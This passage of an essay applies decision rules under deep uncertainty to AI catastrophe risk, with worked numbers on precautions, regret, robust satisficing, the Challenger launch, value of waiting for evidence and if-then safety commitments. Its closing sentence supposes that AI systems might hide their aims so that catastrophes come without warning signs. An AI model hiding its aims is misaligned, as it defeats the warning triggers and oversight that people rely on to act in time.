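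Lohn's practical recommendation, which does not depend on these rules, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers would show whether a 25% estimate rests on evidence or mostly on a prior.

### Two precautions and one range

By expected value, a precaution is worth taking if the risk is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose an existential catastrophe would be a loss of 10,000 units, and two precautions would each prevent it completely. The first costs 1 unit, so it is worth taking if the risk is above 0.01%. The second costs 200 units, so its threshold is 2%.

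The range from 0.1% to 25% lies entirely above the first threshold of 0.01%. Even the sceptic expects the first precaution to prevent a loss of 10 units at a cost of 1, so it is worth taking without settling the dispute about p(doom). The second threshold falls inside the range. The table shows each option's expected loss at both ends of the range and its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option.

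| Second precaution | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without it | 10 | 2,500 |
| Expected loss with it | 200 | 200 |
| Regret from taking it | 190 | 0 |
| Regret from not taking it | 0 | 2,300 |

People who maximise expected value need a single probability, because they might take a precaution if they settle on 5% but not on 1%.

A worst-case rule selects the option with the lowest maximum expected loss. That maximum is 200 with the precaution and 2,500 without it, so the rule selects the precaution. Minimising the largest possible regret gives the same answer, because that regret is 190 with the precaution and 2,300 without it.

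Both rules still require a probability. In this example, the worst-case rule gives the same answers as a p(doom) of 25%, and the least-regret rule gives the same answers as the middle of the range, about 12.5%. Both depend mainly on the pessimistic end, so anyone could change the result by adding one more pessimist to the committee. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.001% hardly changes either probability, but raising the top from 25% to 50% doubles the first and nearly doubles the second.

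A more modest rule is to reject an option only if another does better under every probability in the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this rule with others. The rule requires the first precaution and leaves the second undecided, which seems to be the most that the range alone can justify.

People can also dispute the thresholds. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes a definition of deep uncertainty that includes disagreement about how to value outcomes. If someone includes the loss of future generations and values the catastrophe at 1,000,000 units, the second precaution's threshold falls to 0.02%, and that precaution is also favoured across the whole range.

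### Good enough in most futures

Researchers who study deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine this rule as applied in Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND research institute.

They describe a climate study by Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert picked 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger number, identified the five assumptions that mattered most, and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and new technologies became much better or cheaper with use.

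Applying the rule to AI requires a definition of "well enough". Suppose it means a regret of at most 100 units. Taking the second precaution is then good enough if the risk is between 1% and 25%, and not taking it is good enough between 0.1% and 3%. Taking it is good enough in 96% of the range, measured in percentage points, and not taking it in 12%. But if the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%, the figures become 58% and 62%, and not taking the precaution looks slightly more robust.

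Mogensen and Thorstad raise a general version of this worry, that a measure of how many futures an option does well in looks much like the probability measure people were supposed to lack. They think there may be an answer, but the example shows the rule can't settle the case for the second precaution without a further choice.

Robust Decision Making is more useful as a way to find better options. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains that a first round of analysis can suggest policies nobody had considered. If somebody found a version of the second precaution that cost 8 units instead of 200, its threshold would fall to 0.08%, and the sceptic and the pessimist could both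 support it.

### Do large stakes lower the bar?

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms of today's AI.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. Six months earlier, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had predicted a deadly failure of the seals. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected angrily. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management said it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000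 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Even a small chance that the shuttle Challenger would explode was a good reason to wait for warmer weather, so the engineers did not need to show that an explosion was likely. Price thinks a far smaller chance should be enough to justify caution about a technology that might kill eight billion people. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

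This is a strong argument for investigating warnings about AI, but nobody could use the aviation figure as a safety test today. Airlines can measure their accident rate because there are about 100,000 flights a day. An argument that AI's risk was below 1 in 10 million would have a much higher chance than that of containing a mistake.

How strong the evidence for a warning must be also depends on what people would do in response. Delaying a shuttle launch for better weather is a minor step compared with stopping AI development for decades. Price draws a similar contrast between hospitals and courts. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful, while criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. By the same reasoning, AI companies and governments should investigate a danger on weak evidence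 but need stronger evidence for a burdensome restriction.

A well-known objection is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even the sceptic's 0.1% is 10,000 times the aviation figure. But this reply depends on the experts having good reasons for their numbers, and Thorstad complained that people often assign such probabilities without much argument. When the probability really is tiny, it may also be impossible to tell whether a precaution makes the disaster more or less likely.

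### When a restriction is a mistake

If the true risk is 0.1%, the second precaution costs 200 units and prevents an expected loss of 10. A real restriction of this kind could slow progress in medicine, science and education, where people already use AI. Mengesha (2026) adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that regulators have to hold developers accountable without driving innovation to other countries.

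Restrictions can also increase the risk they are meant to reduce, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Suppose the first precaution, which costs 1 unit, drives some work to less careful developers and so adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Its threshold then rises from 0.01% to 0.21%, which is inside the range, and the sceptic should oppose it. A cheap precaution is therefore an easy choice only if it also has almost no chance of making things worse, which is easier to believe of incident reporting than of a ban.

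The worst-case rule is of little help here if it ignores probabilities, because the worst possible outcome is catastrophe with or without the restriction.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Governments also have to decide when to act, and they face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early and waiting are both risky. Early action can go wrong. For example, rules based on the computing power used to train a model may now be less effective, because developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions.

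Waiting has its own problems. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but major laws usually take years to pass. Companies also keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves, so a government that waits may still not see it.

A study is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose a study of AI risk has an 80% chance of an alarming result if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The table shows how the study would affect three people considering the second precaution, which is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%.

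| Estimate before the study | After an alarming result | After a reassuring result | Does the result affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% | No, never worth taking |
| 3% | 11% | 0.8% | Yes |
| 25% | 57% | 7.7% | No, always worth taking |

Whatever the study finds, the sceptic would skip the precaution and the pessimist would take it. The study is useful to people whose estimates are between about 0.5% and 7.5%. Without it, the person at 3% would take the precaution now, at a cost of 200 units. If they wait for the study and take the precaution only after an alarming result, their expected loss falls to about 104 units, as long as waiting does no harm. But if there is more than about a 49% chance that the result will come too late for the precaution to work, they should act now.

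Governments can make waiting less dangerous by getting evidence sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that policymakers help researchers by setting up ways for leading developers to report evidence about their systems. Such reporting is probably a small enough burden to be worthwhile even to a sceptic, and it would help people decide about more burdensome precautions.

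Whether people can undo a decision also matters. A company that keeps a model's weights private this year can publish them next year, but it cannot recall them once they are public. If the company expects to learn more about the danger soon, it has a reason to delay, even if publishing now has a slightly higher expected value on present evidence. Delay still has a downside, because open models are especially valuable to researchers with few resources. Governments may also find it hard to repeal a restriction once they have built institutions around it, so an expiry date can be useful in an early rule.

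### Warning signs agreed in advance

Developers can also decide now what they will do if a particular warning sign appears. Many leading AI companies have made such "if-then commitments". For example, a company may promise stronger security and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. These commitments prompted several companies to add extra safeguards in 2025. Companies act earlier if they must add safeguards whenever they can't rule out the danger than if they must add them only once the danger is proven.

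Mengesha argues that people who can't agree on the probability of a disaster can still say what they would do if they saw signs of one. Policies that depend on an agreed forecast tend to end in gridlock, or to fail when the forecast is wrong. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for specified scenarios. These organizations could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

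Deciding where to set a trigger is hard because one that is too sensitive causes false alarms, which damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it, while one that is not sensitive enough lets harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which groups had to contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes. AI companies are in a similar position, because nobody knows which capability would make a catastrophe possible.

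Companies may also fail to keep their promises. Bengio and colleagues report that most of these commitments are voluntary, that outsiders have done little to check compliance, and that companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Unlike nuclear and aviation regulators, AI companies usually don't set an explicit numerical limit on risk.

Even a trigger that everyone obeys helps only if the warning comes before the catastrophe. Suppose 70% of AI catastrophes would be preceded by an agreed sign, early enough for the second precaution to work. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% then faces a 0.9% risk of one without warning. That is below the 2% threshold, so they can reasonably wait for the sign if false alarms are rare. Someone who puts the risk at 25% faces a 7.5% risk of a catastrophe without warning, so they should want the precaution now. If AI systems hide their aims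 and only 20% of catastrophes would come with a warning, even the person at 3% faces a 2.4% risk of an unannounced catastrophe and should not wait.
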